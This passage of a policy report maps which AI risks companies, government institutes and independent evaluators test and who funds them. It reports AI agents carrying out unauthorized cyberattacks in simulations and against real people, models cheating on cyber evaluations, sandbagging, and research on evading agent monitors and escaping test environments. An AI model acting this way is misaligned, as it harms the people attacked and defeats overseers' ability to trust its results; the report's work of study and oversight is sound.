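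Companies now report slightly more, even though overall coverage fell from 53% to 47%. Coverage fell because the newer edition added Mistral, which reports nothing, and a manipulation column, which is mostly empty. For the eight companies and four domains in both editions, the number of filled cells rose from 17 to 19, bringing coverage to 59%.

The whole increase came from Meta, which reported tests in two of the four domains for Llama 4 and in all four for Muse Spark. The other seven companies reported tests in the same number of domains as before, although all of them had a newer model. These results show no general move toward wider testing by developers.

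The Institute also publishes letter grades, which seven outside experts gave each company for each broad area of safety practice. These grades don't measure coverage, because the experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the risk assessment grade also reflects things like external testing and rewards for people who find flaws. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-, and the remaining four failed.

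By the count above, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each cover one more domain than OpenAI, although two of the reviewers named OpenAI as having the broadest coverage of risks. Those reviewers may have been considering how many tests OpenAI runs in each domain and how many outside organizations it involves. Both are reasonable measures of breadth that a matrix of domains doesn't show.

Another reviewer called the companies' choice of risks "overly narrow" and criticized them for not explaining how they choose. The Index can't fully correct for this, because its five columns closely follow the risks that the companies already test. A risk that all nine companies ignored would appear as an empty column only if the Institute had added a column for it.

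### Promises compared with reports

Five companies appear in both matrices. The Institute found no published framework at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, so their reports can't be compared with one. The Index doesn't cover the other seven developers in Bengio and colleagues' table. These include NVIDIA and Cohere, the only two whose frameworks mention discrimination, so the matrices can't show whether either company tested for it.

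Here are the remaining five, with the frameworks updated as above. Loss of control counts as a promise to test for misalignment.

| Company | Promised and reported | Reported but not promised | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Biological and chemical, AI research, misalignment | Cyber, manipulation | – |
| Google DeepMind | All five domains | – | – |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI research | Misalignment | Manipulation |
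| Meta | Biological and chemical, cyber, misalignment | AI research | Manipulation |
| xAI | Biological and chemical, cyber, misalignment | – | AI research, manipulation |

No company promised to cover a domain and then reported nothing. The frameworks cover 17 of the 25 pairs, and the system cards report at least one test for every one of them. (Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect after the Index had closed, but the company's decisions on Opus 4.7 already used the same kinds of threshold.)

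Some companies tested for more risks than they had promised to. Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 on two influence campaigns, one to suppress votes and one to deepen political divisions, though its policy has no threshold for manipulation. Meta tested for the ability to do AI research as part of its work on loss of control. OpenAI's misalignment tests are a borderline case. Its framework lists sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, as a research category, which OpenAI considers important to study but hasn't tied safeguards to set levels of capability for, as it has for its three main categories.

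The frameworks of OpenAI, Meta and xAI don't promise tests for manipulation, so these companies' empty cells for that risk are not broken promises. An official who wants them to run such tests would need the frameworks to change before asking the companies to honor them.

Under new state laws, a developer's own framework partly determines what it has to report. California requires large developers releasing a new frontier model to publish a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks, along with the results and the extent of outside involvement. New York and Illinois have passed similar provisions.

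A developer can also keep a promise to test a whole domain fairly easily, because one test in that domain is enough. Anthropic's framework covered CBRN in 2025, and the company reported many biological tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the previous edition of the Index notes that neither Anthropic nor anyone outside it had evaluated the model for chemical risk. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic's panel of expert testers included two chemists and nine biologists. A matrix with a single column for biological and chemical risk doesn't show this improvement, because both models get a "yes".

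OpenAI's framework also covers biological and chemical capabilities, but the tests the Institute lists for GPT-5.5 are about virology, laboratory protocols, proteins and DNA. The test closest to chemistry compares the model's knowledge of biochemistry with an earlier model's. OpenAI says it prioritizes biology because the potential harm is greater, which is a sensible reason.

xAI's promise on loss of control is thinner again. What it reports for Grok 4.1 is the pair of tests for dishonesty and sycophancy. A model that flatters people might be untrustworthy in more serious ways, but the tests don't show whether it could evade monitoring or sabotage research. The scores for deception and manipulation both got worse with this model, and xAI's card assigned no risk level to the result.

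Companies can also run a test late or poorly. When it revised its policy in October 2024, Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the old one and found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests had also left out basic methods for getting the best performance from a model, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Normally only the developer can see such lapses, so they would not have shown up in a matrix of published tests.

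### Different evidence in the same column

Two companies can get a "yes" in the same column for measuring quite different things, and manipulation is the clearest case. Anthropic used two scenarios to test whether Opus 4.7 could run an influence campaign, including managing fake personas and coordinating their posts. The company concluded that a person would still have to direct most of the steps.

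Google DeepMind focused more on whether its model could change individual people's beliefs. In a study with human participants, the odds of a change in belief were up to 3.6 times as high with Gemini 3.1 Pro as with a comparison that used no AI. The company also used simulated conversations to measure how often the model used manipulative techniques. A model could be bad at running a network of fake accounts but very good at changing one person's mind, so neither company's result can substitute for the other's.

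The three leading companies also approach AI research differently:

- OpenAI gives the model research work from inside the company. In one test it has to diagnose 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments. Another has 20 problems that each held up senior staff for at least a day.
- Google DeepMind uses RE-Bench, a public set of seven research tasks that would each take a person several hours. It leaves out two because they need internet access.
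- Anthropic runs tasks of this kind but does not use them for its decision. It looks at whether its models are improving faster than the earlier trend would predict, and asks whether they could replace its research staff.

Anthropic's method follows from how it defines the threshold. Under its policy, AI research counts as automated if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress, so that two years of progress happen in one. For example, if computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is 9 times, and a doubled rate would make it 81 times. A benchmark of research tasks can't show whether the rate has doubled. A senior employee judges whether models could replace the staff, and an outsider can't repeat that judgment. Anthropic admitted in February 2026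 that its assessments of an earlier AI research threshold had become more subjective than it would like.

Even when two companies do use similar tests, they can report the scores in ways that aren't comparable. For its hacking challenges, OpenAI reports pass@12, the chance that a model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. A model that solves a challenge 20% of the time has a pass@1 of 20%. If its attempts are independent, its pass@12 is

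1 − 0.8¹² = 0.93, or 93%.

The higher figure is a fair measure of the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, and the lower one measures how reliable the model is for a user. Anyone comparing companies needs to know which figure they are looking at. The two are easy to confuse, and the Index describes Anthropic's score on Cybench, another set of hacking challenges, as pass@10 in one place and pass@1 in two others. Anthropic seems to have made ten attempts at each challenge and reported the average.

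A "yes" can also rest partly on tests of another model. The system card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to a report on Gemini 3 Pro for more detail, and the Institute used both to fill in Google DeepMind's row. The company had also changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of safety tests, though it described the changes. Some tests have also become too easy. Anthropic notes that the newest models score close to the maximum on nearly all of the hacking challenges of this type. A developer can still get a "yes" for such a test, but the test can no longer show whether the next model is more dangerous.

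No row includes results from a human uplift trial. In such a trial, researchers give one group of people access to an AI model and compare their performance on a dangerous task, or a harmless substitute, with that of a group without access. The Institute found no such trial for any of the nine models in its summer edition. Anthropic had run them for Opus 4.6, the model before Opus 4.7. Panoplia Laboratories, an outside group, ran one in a real laboratory with several models, including the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

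This omission is serious because developers often promise to test how much a model helps people. Anthropic's threshold for known biological weapons is whether a model can significantly help people who have basic training make and use one. For Opus 4.7, the company relied on ratings from experts who probed the model and judged how much it would help, on long virology tasks the model did by itself, and on tests of knowledge and skill. It concluded that it was hard to be confident either way, and kept its stronger safeguards.

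## Which risks do government institutes test?

UK AISI and its American counterpart both published cyber results for DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, although DeepSeek's row is empty in the Future of Life Institute's table of what companies report. A map that used only system cards would miss these results.

An institute's row is harder to fill in than a company's because institutes don't issue a system card for every model they test, and they share some results only with governments and developers. Anyone filling in the row has to rely on mission statements, blog posts and a few longer reports. A mission statement shows only that an institute intends to test for a risk, so confirming that it has done so requires a published result.

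### What UK AISI sets out to test

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post from October 2024, lists four priorities:

- misuse, meaning whether a model helps people cause harm, chiefly with chemical or biological weapons or cyberattacks
- societal impacts, such as whether a model can manipulate people's beliefs or gives unsafe advice
- autonomous systems, meaning agents that carry out a series of actions by themselves in ways that might limit human oversight
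- safeguards, meaning how well a developer's protections hold up when someone tries to get around them

AISI chose areas where the potential harm was greatest, where government had special expertise, and where it would not duplicate work elsewhere. Its work still overlaps with most developers' frameworks, which already cover biological weapons and cyberattacks. Some overlap is necessary because AISI also sees independent checks on companies' claims as a main purpose of outside testing, and those checks require a government to test some of the same things as the developer. The post doesn't explain how staff find out what other outside testers are doing.

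AISI also described a pilot scheme with three levels of testing. Light testing is automated and takes a few days. Standard testing takes one to two weeks and adds manual work, such as devising new ways around the safeguards. Elevated testing can take several weeks and may include a human uplift study. Staff move a model up a level if the results are surprising or worrying. This saves time, but a model that seems unremarkable at first gets only light testing. AISI called it an open question how far light testing can replace deeper testing.

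AISI doesn't present a completed round of tests as proof that a model is safe. In the same post, it called the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to work as certification. It also wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to find the most a determined user could get a model to do.

### What UK AISI has published

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, was the institute's first public overview of its results. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the report's main areas as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behavior, safeguards and human influence. By then, AISI had tested more than 30 models over two years. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute had shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies. During those two years, much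 of AISI's row would have looked blank to the public, even though the institute was running the tests.

A trend report gives only part of what a map of AI testing needs. It confirms, for example, that AISI tests whether models can help with biology, but it doesn't show which model got which result.

AISI published more results of that kind in 2026, mostly about cyber risk. Four of its blog posts from January to late October name a general-purpose model in the title. Three of them assess the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3. The fourth is about GPT-6 Astra carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks in a simulation.

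AISI put only two of the year's posts in its "Chem-Bio" category, both on 26 October. One study tested whether filtering the training data of an open-weight protein model, whose weights anyone can download, can make it safer. The filtering worked, but further training could undo it. The other study tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. Neither study measures how much a particular chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon.

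Biology and chemistry were among AISI's first priorities, and it hasn't necessarily stopped testing for those risks. Dangerous findings tend to stay confidential, so the public record probably overstates how much of AISI's effort goes into cyber.

### UK AISI's cyber results

AISI measures cyber ability with narrow tasks and cyber ranges. Each narrow task tests a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking encryption. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes a set of 70 such tasks at four levels of difficulty. Cyber ranges are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

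Models quickly got better at the ranges. GPT-5.5 was only the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that by late July 2026, four publicly available closed-weight models had completed The Last Ones, and the strongest succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on the Zero Energy range.

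AISI has also published several reasons to be careful with these scores. Evaluators usually limit how much computing power an agent can use, and AISI found that raising the limit changes which tasks agents can solve and how fast frontier capabilities appear to improve. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In 2024 it warned that a model's performance can vary greatly between types of cyber task, so a poor result in one type doesn't rule out a strong one in another.

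The GPT-6 Astra post is hard to assign to a single risk category. In AISI's simulations, the model carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The ability to carry out these attacks belongs under cyber, but doing so without authorization is evidence about loss of control. Recording the post only under cyber would understate AISI's work on loss of control.

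In a similar case outside a simulation, AISI discovered during a routine cyber evaluation that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. It published an incident report and then, in October, an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack. Although the evaluation was designed to measure cyber ability, it produced some of AISI's most important evidence about loss of control.

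### Loss of control, AI research and influence

AISI also tests for loss of control directly. In November 2025 it published alignment evaluations of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. In 2026 it tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, introduced a benchmark for whether agents can break out of a sealed test environment, and attacked the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own agents. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports, based on AISI's pre-deployment tests, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening.

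The evidence on automated AI research is less direct. The Russian business magazine Inc. Russia reports that AISI's leaders sent the British prime minister a letter, which they published on 30 November. They warned that using AI to build better AI could greatly speed up progress as early as 2027, and that nobody has reliable evidence that existing safety measures would control much stronger systems. They drew on AISI's three years of work, but many of their figures came from the developers. One was Anthropic's estimate that Claude, under human supervision, did most of the work in 26% of the company's research tasks in August. Treating the letter as proof that AISI had tested for automated research would put Anthropic's estimate on the map twice, once under each organization.

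According to the letter, companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. A map that lists only released models would have no place to record tests of unreleased ones.

AISI's "Human Influence" posts cover subjects that few developers mention in their frameworks. In 2026 AISI reported on sycophancy and introduced a five-language test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. It has also published a large study of persuasion. Elsewhere it has measured how much models could help with fraud.

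### What the American center tests

CAISI is now called CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is the main contact within the US government for companies that want help with testing and research on commercial "SI" systems. SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) explains.

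The mandate names no particular risks, so anyone mapping the center's coverage has to rely on the tests it has run. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 covered cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Only cybersecurity is a risk domain. The other tests measure general capability, which helps officials compare countries but reveals little about specific harms.

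CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the center also has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release. These agreements show only that the center expects access, so it would be premature to fill in cells for the three companies.

In chemistry, the center works with Scale AI, a private company. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the resulting benchmark, DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or harmful purposes. Scale tested roughly 30 models, which answered about half of the questions accurately, and the best reached about 67%. The models often answered even when they identified a possible harmful use.

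DualChem is useful partly because chemistry gets less attention than biology in developers' tests. Scale ran the models and announced the results, so the entry belongs in Scale's row. If CAISSI runs the benchmark itself, that will be a government test. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them, but this also makes the benchmark harder for anyone else to check.

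On 24 November 2026, the center's latest publication, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), invited public comments on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do things. The guide could eventually make human uplift trials easier to run and compare, though it doesn't add a result for any model.

### How changes of mandate affect the map

The UK and the US have both renamed their institutes, with different consequences for the map.

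In February 2025, the British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its published work has shifted less from society towards weapons and cyberattacks than the new name suggests. The areas in the Trends Report are close to the four priorities from 2024, although "human influence" is narrower than "societal impacts". AISI has also continued to publish on social questions, including whether chatbots mislead voters and how much AI raises productivity at work, so removing these topics from the map when the name changed would have been a mistake.

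The American institute was also an AI safety institute in 2024, but it has since dropped "safety" from its name. According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News on 8 November 2026, the institute has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress began asking in August why its reports on AI systems had stopped. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the institute's staff to report to it informally. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* adds that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, and that a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, which houses the institute.

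Some critics worry that political pressure could lead the center to soften or withhold its findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. More money would help, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

For this map, the halt in publication matters more than the center's reporting line. The center could now be testing more models than ever under its new agreements while the map shows less of that testing. The Kimi K3 assessment of 23 July appears to be the last result for a named model that the center published before the halt. The draft guide in November doesn't contradict the Associated Press report, because an agency can publish advice on how to test without publishing its test results.

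### Joint and separate tests by the UK and the US

The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test advanced models together and to share research, staff and model access. That year they published joint pre-deployment evaluations of two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December.

Their joint assessment of July 2026 was different. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so the institutes could test it without the kind of access that only a developer can give. These are the main results, as The Decoder reports them:

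| Measure | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score on ExploitBench | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model gained full control | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

ExploitBench is a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that uses 41 real flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is another Chinese open-weight model.

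The institutes turned off the American models' outer safeguards for these tests. Kimi K3 helped with the attacks without any such change, so the gap in what the public could get from the models is probably smaller than these scores suggest.

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. This shows that the model can complete it, but ten attempts are too few to estimate reliably how often it would succeed. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 0.3% to 45%.

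The American center and AISI have also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro separately. The American center put it roughly eight months behind the leading US models. In AISI's tests, it matched Claude Opus 4.5 on narrow cyber tasks. Opus 4.5 had come out in November 2025, about five months before the American evaluation. But on The Last Ones, DeepSeek's model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is even older. That result is closer to the American estimate, so the narrow tasks alone make the two institutes seem to disagree more than they do.

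The two institutes seem to disagree about the trend. The American center described a widening gap between Chinese and American models, while AISI's July analysis found that open models had narrowed their gap with closed models in cyber from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. Both could be right, because the American center compared countries across five subjects and AISI compared open with closed models in only one. The Decoder is more skeptical. It notes that another independent index shows the gap between the countries holding steady, and says the American center probably has a political agenda.

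A coverage matrix would list two government testers for DeepSeek V4 Pro on cyber. Having both is useful because they used different tests, and a policymaker who read only one report could have misjudged how quickly the gap was changing.

### The international network

Ten governments and public bodies, including the European Commission, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a British government announcement, reports that members chose the new name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 and that the UK became the network's coordinator.

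The network has run three joint exercises:

| Date | What members tested | Named participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | One model, on two testing platforms | Network members |
| February 2025 | How well models follow safety rules in different languages | Singapore, Japan and the UK led, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea |
| July 2025 | Whether AI agents leak sensitive information or assist with fraud and cyberattacks | The same nine |

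The details of the second and third exercises come from two 2025 pages by the Australian Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* and *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*. Neither lists the United States as a participant. The second page lists Japan as one of the leaders of the July exercise, whereas Adan and colleagues credit Singapore and the UK with leading the testing. Japan may have helped organize the exercise without leading the tests.

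The main aim of the exercises was to align methods. In the pilot, members compared how they had each set up the tests and how the differences affected the results. They used two software platforms, AISI's Inspect and another called Moonshot, partly to see how well the tools could work together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported mainly on the testing process and much less on the model. The Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes a similar goal for the second exercise, to build common testing practices. AISI wrote that members came together for the third to align how they evaluate agents.

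Members divided some of the work within an exercise. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) states that the EU AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, was one of three members that ran the cyber tests in July 2025. That is a published basis for a cyber entry in the EU's row, but it's weaker than AISI's because the exercise was meant to teach members how to test agents, and it could succeed at that without establishing whether a particular model was dangerous.

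These accounts show no sign of a lasting agreement that one country will cover biology and another cyber. In 2026 the network kept working on evaluation methods. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes a new focus on the science behind evaluation, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* introduced a best-practice document after a July meeting in Seoul.

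Common methods could still make it easier for countries to divide the work later. South Korea can rely on a Singaporean test only if its officials understand how Singapore ran it and agree that the method is sound. Until then, each country has a reason to repeat the test.

### Published results and stated mandates

Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada are on the map because their institutes took part in the joint exercises, but those exercises can't show what each institute tests by itself. Anyone compiling the map would need to search each institute's publications, in its own language, before leaving a cell blank.

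Evidence from China needs the same care. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a broad review led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the World Internet Conference, covers five risk areas, ranging from crime and misinformation to catastrophic risks such as loss of control. The writing team included the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI). The risk analysis draws on evaluations from academia and industry, incident records and expert judgments. The review shows which risks Beijing-AISI takes seriously, but anyone mapping who tests which risks would have to trace each evaluation to the organization that ran it.

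The review also assessed how well prepared 24 countries are to govern advanced AI, using public information. Most were relatively strong on institutions and weaker on technical safety and evaluation. A country can set up an institute much faster than it can build a team that tests models well, so a map based on institutes' mandates will exaggerate what governments can do.

Here is the strength of the evidence for each entry:

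| Institute | Risk | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI | Cyber | Results for named models, including GPT-6.2 Astra |
| UK AISI | Loss of control | Results for named models, including GPT-6 Astra |
| UK AISI | Biology and chemistry | Trends across models, and research on biological AI tools |
| UK AISI | Automated AI research | A warning that relies heavily on developers' figures |
| CAISSI | Cyber | Results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 |
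| CAISSI | Chemistry | A benchmark that a partner developed and ran |
| EU AI Office | Cyber | Tests of agents in a joint exercise |
| Japan and Singapore | Safety across languages, and risks from agents | Leading roles in joint exercises |
| Canada and South Korea | Safety across languages, and risks from agents | Participation in joint exercises |
| Beijing-AISI | Five broad areas | A review of other organizations' evidence |

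Only three of these entries are backed by an institute's own results for named models. Two cover cyber, and the third is AISI's work on loss of control. On this evidence, the public depends on one government institute for independent results about loss of control. If AISI lost access to unreleased models, it could still test public ones, but it could no longer warn developers about problems before release.

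## Which risks do independent evaluators test, and who pays them?

Like UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research test for loss of control. Other independent evaluators specialize in biology, cyberattacks or ways around a model's safeguards. Most independent evaluators need a developer's permission to test a model before release, and some also take the developer's money. A map should therefore record who paid for a test as well as who ran it.

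### 519 evaluations and their funders

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, comes closest to mapping which organizations test which AI risks. It matches every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organization that ran it and to that organization's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves.

That leaves about 166 outside evaluations, or 2.2 per card, compared with 4.7 internal ones. These are averages, and many cards may cite no outside tests. The total counts evaluations rather than testers, so a firm that ran three sets of cyber tests on one model could account for three of the 166.

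A count based on system cards misses any test that the developer didn't cite. For example, METR has evaluated several DeepSeek models without the company's involvement. Outsiders also often publish their findings long after the card comes out. The outside share of all testing is therefore probably higher than 32%.

The paper found that the same outside evaluators help evaluate several developers and that some get funding from those companies. Most of the evaluators' funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it is more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

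To illustrate a comparison with chance, suppose 20 evaluators each have one main funder, and there are ten possible funders. If chance alone matched them, the split would rarely be an even two each, and some funders would probably have four or five. But suppose two funders had six evaluators each and the other eight had one each. By the chi-squared test, a standard way to compare a split with chance, one at least that uneven would come up by chance only about 2% of the time. Anyone who found that pattern could reasonably conclude that chance hadn't produced it.

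This concentration may still have an innocent cause. Few funders take an interest in AI testing, and their budgets vary widely, so it would be surprising if the money were spread at random. The greater concern is that several evaluators could lose the same funder at once and have few others to turn to. The paper relies on what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss some ties.

### Who specializes in what

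A total for all domains can't show whether outsiders test biology more than manipulation. For that, a mapmaker has to look at the evaluators one by one. Here are some of the main ones, with what is public about their payment:

| Evaluator | Specialty | Examples of its work | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | AI research, loss of control | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | None, but it accepts model access and tokens |
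| Apollo Research | Scheming, sandbagging | GPT-5.5, Muse Spark | Probably paid by OpenAI |
| SecureBio | Biology | GPT-6.2 Astra, Muse Spark | Probably paid by OpenAI |
| Irregular | Cyber | GPT-6.2 Astra, Muse Spark | Probably paid by OpenAI |
| Gray Swan | Ways around safeguards | GPT-5 | Not stated |
| FAR.AI | Ways around safeguards, manipulation | GPT-5, tests for the EU AI Office | A charitable grant for the EU work |
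| Apart Research | Manipulation | Tests for the EU AI Office | A charitable grant of $200,000 |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Model evaluations, adversarial testing | Muse Spark, work inside Anthropic | Anthropic funds its work there |

The "probably" entries are inferences from what OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute for its Summer 2026 Index. OpenAI reported that METR and the British and American government institutes have no financial ties to it and don't depend on it commercially. It didn't report either of these things about Apollo, SecureBio or Irregular, though it did report that none of the three has governance ties to the company. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, and some decline. It hasn't published how much it pays each one or what share of the evaluator's income that is, which would show dependence better than a yes or no.

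METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR "does not accept compensation for this work". But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which companies measure and charge for model use. Testing a frontier model can use a lot of tokens, so listing only cash in METR's entry would leave out support it might struggle to replace.

The same page lists 15 METR reports on particular models since March 2023. The developer was a partner in 12 of them, and the other three cover Chinese models that anyone can download. Nine of the reports date from 2025 and only two from 2026. Over the same period, METR began doing more work on the companies themselves. METR's *Featured Research* lists five reviews and investigations between March and August 2026, including two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. A map with a row for each evaluator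 and a column for each model would therefore understate METR's activity.

Only two of the nine companies in the Institute's Index clearly reported testing for manipulation. The EU AI Office needs such tests to enforce the EU's rules, and in an unusual arrangement, a philanthropic funder, Founders Pledge, is paying FAR.AI and Apart Research to develop them. Apart's grant was for a six-month task force to produce measures the Office could use before its new powers took effect in August. Google DeepMind's outside testers covered related harms for Gemini 3.1 Pro, including radicalization and damage to democracy.

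Some funding already comes from the industry collectively. The Frontier Model Forum coordinated and helped fund Panoplia Laboratories' human uplift trial, an expensive kind of study that would not obviously have belonged in any single developer's system card.

### How companies compare on outside testing

The Future of Life Institute has an indicator for external testing before a model's release. The indicator covers four kinds of independence: whether the evaluator belongs to a separate institution, whether it chooses its own methods, how freely it can use the model, and whether it can publish. For each company, staff record who tested what, what access they had, how the developer protected their data, and when the testing took place.

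For the summer edition, the Institute also asked companies whether each evaluator had financial ties to them, governance ties, or a material commercial dependency. Five of the nine companies answered the survey. Four named outside testers for their leading model:

| Company and model | Named testers | Deepest access reported | Control over publication | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | A pre-release version, with its full written reasoning | Evaluators may publish after company review | Not stated |
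| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular, UK AISI, CAISI | A version without training to refuse harmful requests | Pre-release results need OpenAI's approval | Offered to all |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Safety filters off | The company has the final say on its summary | Yes |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular, Scale AI, HandshakeAI, Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design | A version without training to refuse harmful requests | Not stated | Not stated |

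Z.ai told the Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing for GLM 5. The Institute found no details of outside testing for xAI's Grok 4.1, and no public mention of any for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

The table has 17 company-tester pairs but only 12 testers. Apollo appears three times, and UK AISI, SecureBio and Irregular appear twice each, so these four organizations account for more than half the pairs. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* describes this recurrence, which the table shows on a small scale.

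Meta has the longest list, but the organizations on it did different kinds of work. Scale AI and HandshakeAI tested how well Muse Spark resists harmful requests, and Irregular tested its cyber abilities. Deloitte, Faculty, SecureBio and Frontier Design helped with biosecurity, including designing experiments and interpreting results. Helping a company design its own tests is useful, but it isn't independent testing. A coder who counted names would record four biology testers without establishing that any of them tested the model separately.

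Google DeepMind names three testers (Dreadnode, Vaultis and Apollo) and four domains (CBRN, cyber, loss of control and manipulation), but the Institute doesn't record which tester covered which domain. Apollo probably tested loss of control, given its specialty. The cells for the other three domains would have to list all three testers as possibilities.

Google DeepMind has become more open about its testers. In the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, it described those for Gemini 2.5 Pro only as civil society and commercial organizations, without naming any. Meta had reported no outside testing of Llama 4 and now names eight outside testers. Two other companies now disclose less. Z.ai had said that CAICT, a Chinese state research academy, tested its earlier GLM-4.6 for general safety issues. xAI had told the Institute that outsiders tested Grok 4, though it didn't name them. It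 didn't answer the survey this time, so its blank entry may reflect the missing response more than a change in testing.

When and for how long evaluators test a model can matter as much as who they are. At both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had before release was between two and three weeks. OpenAI's outside tests finished after the company had begun using GPT-5.5 widely internally, while Meta's finished before wide internal use of Muse Spark. An evaluator checking whether a model might sabotage its developer's research would want to finish before the developer's researchers started relying on it.

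A separate indicator covers independent review, in which a developer commissions outsiders to check its evaluations and the conclusions it drew from them. The Institute wrote "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies. METR had published both of its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports before the Index closed on June 3, but one covered Claude Opus 4.6 and the other covered Anthropic's February risk report, while the Institute was assessing Opus 4.7. The "Not Mentioned" entry for Anthropic is correct under the Institute's rules, but a reader could easily take it to mean that no outsider had checked any of Anthropic's reasoning.

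### Does it matter who pays?

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) argues that developers' money makes evaluators less credible, even without fraud. Many evaluators are small and may come to rely on a single company's contracts. Their staff may still hold shares in a developer where they used to work, or hope for a job at one later. The paper's evidence comes from financial auditing, where studies have found that such incentives bias findings in management's favor. Its main example is Arthur Andersen, the auditor that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and overlooked signs of fraud there.

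They propose a pooled fund. AI companies would pay into it, and the fund would choose the evaluators and pay them. If a company contributed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, then at the spending levels Koivula and Tlaie used, the amounts would be:

0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

An independent nonprofit would run the fund and set standards for who could qualify. Evaluators would have to switch companies after a set period to keep them from growing too close to any one company.

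With a fund like this, an evaluator could publish a damning report without risking its next contract with the same company. But the industry would still supply most of the money and could reduce it, so evaluators would not be independent of the industry. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, to start the fund. The plan's success would depend largely on whether the nonprofit could resist pressure from all of its contributors at once.

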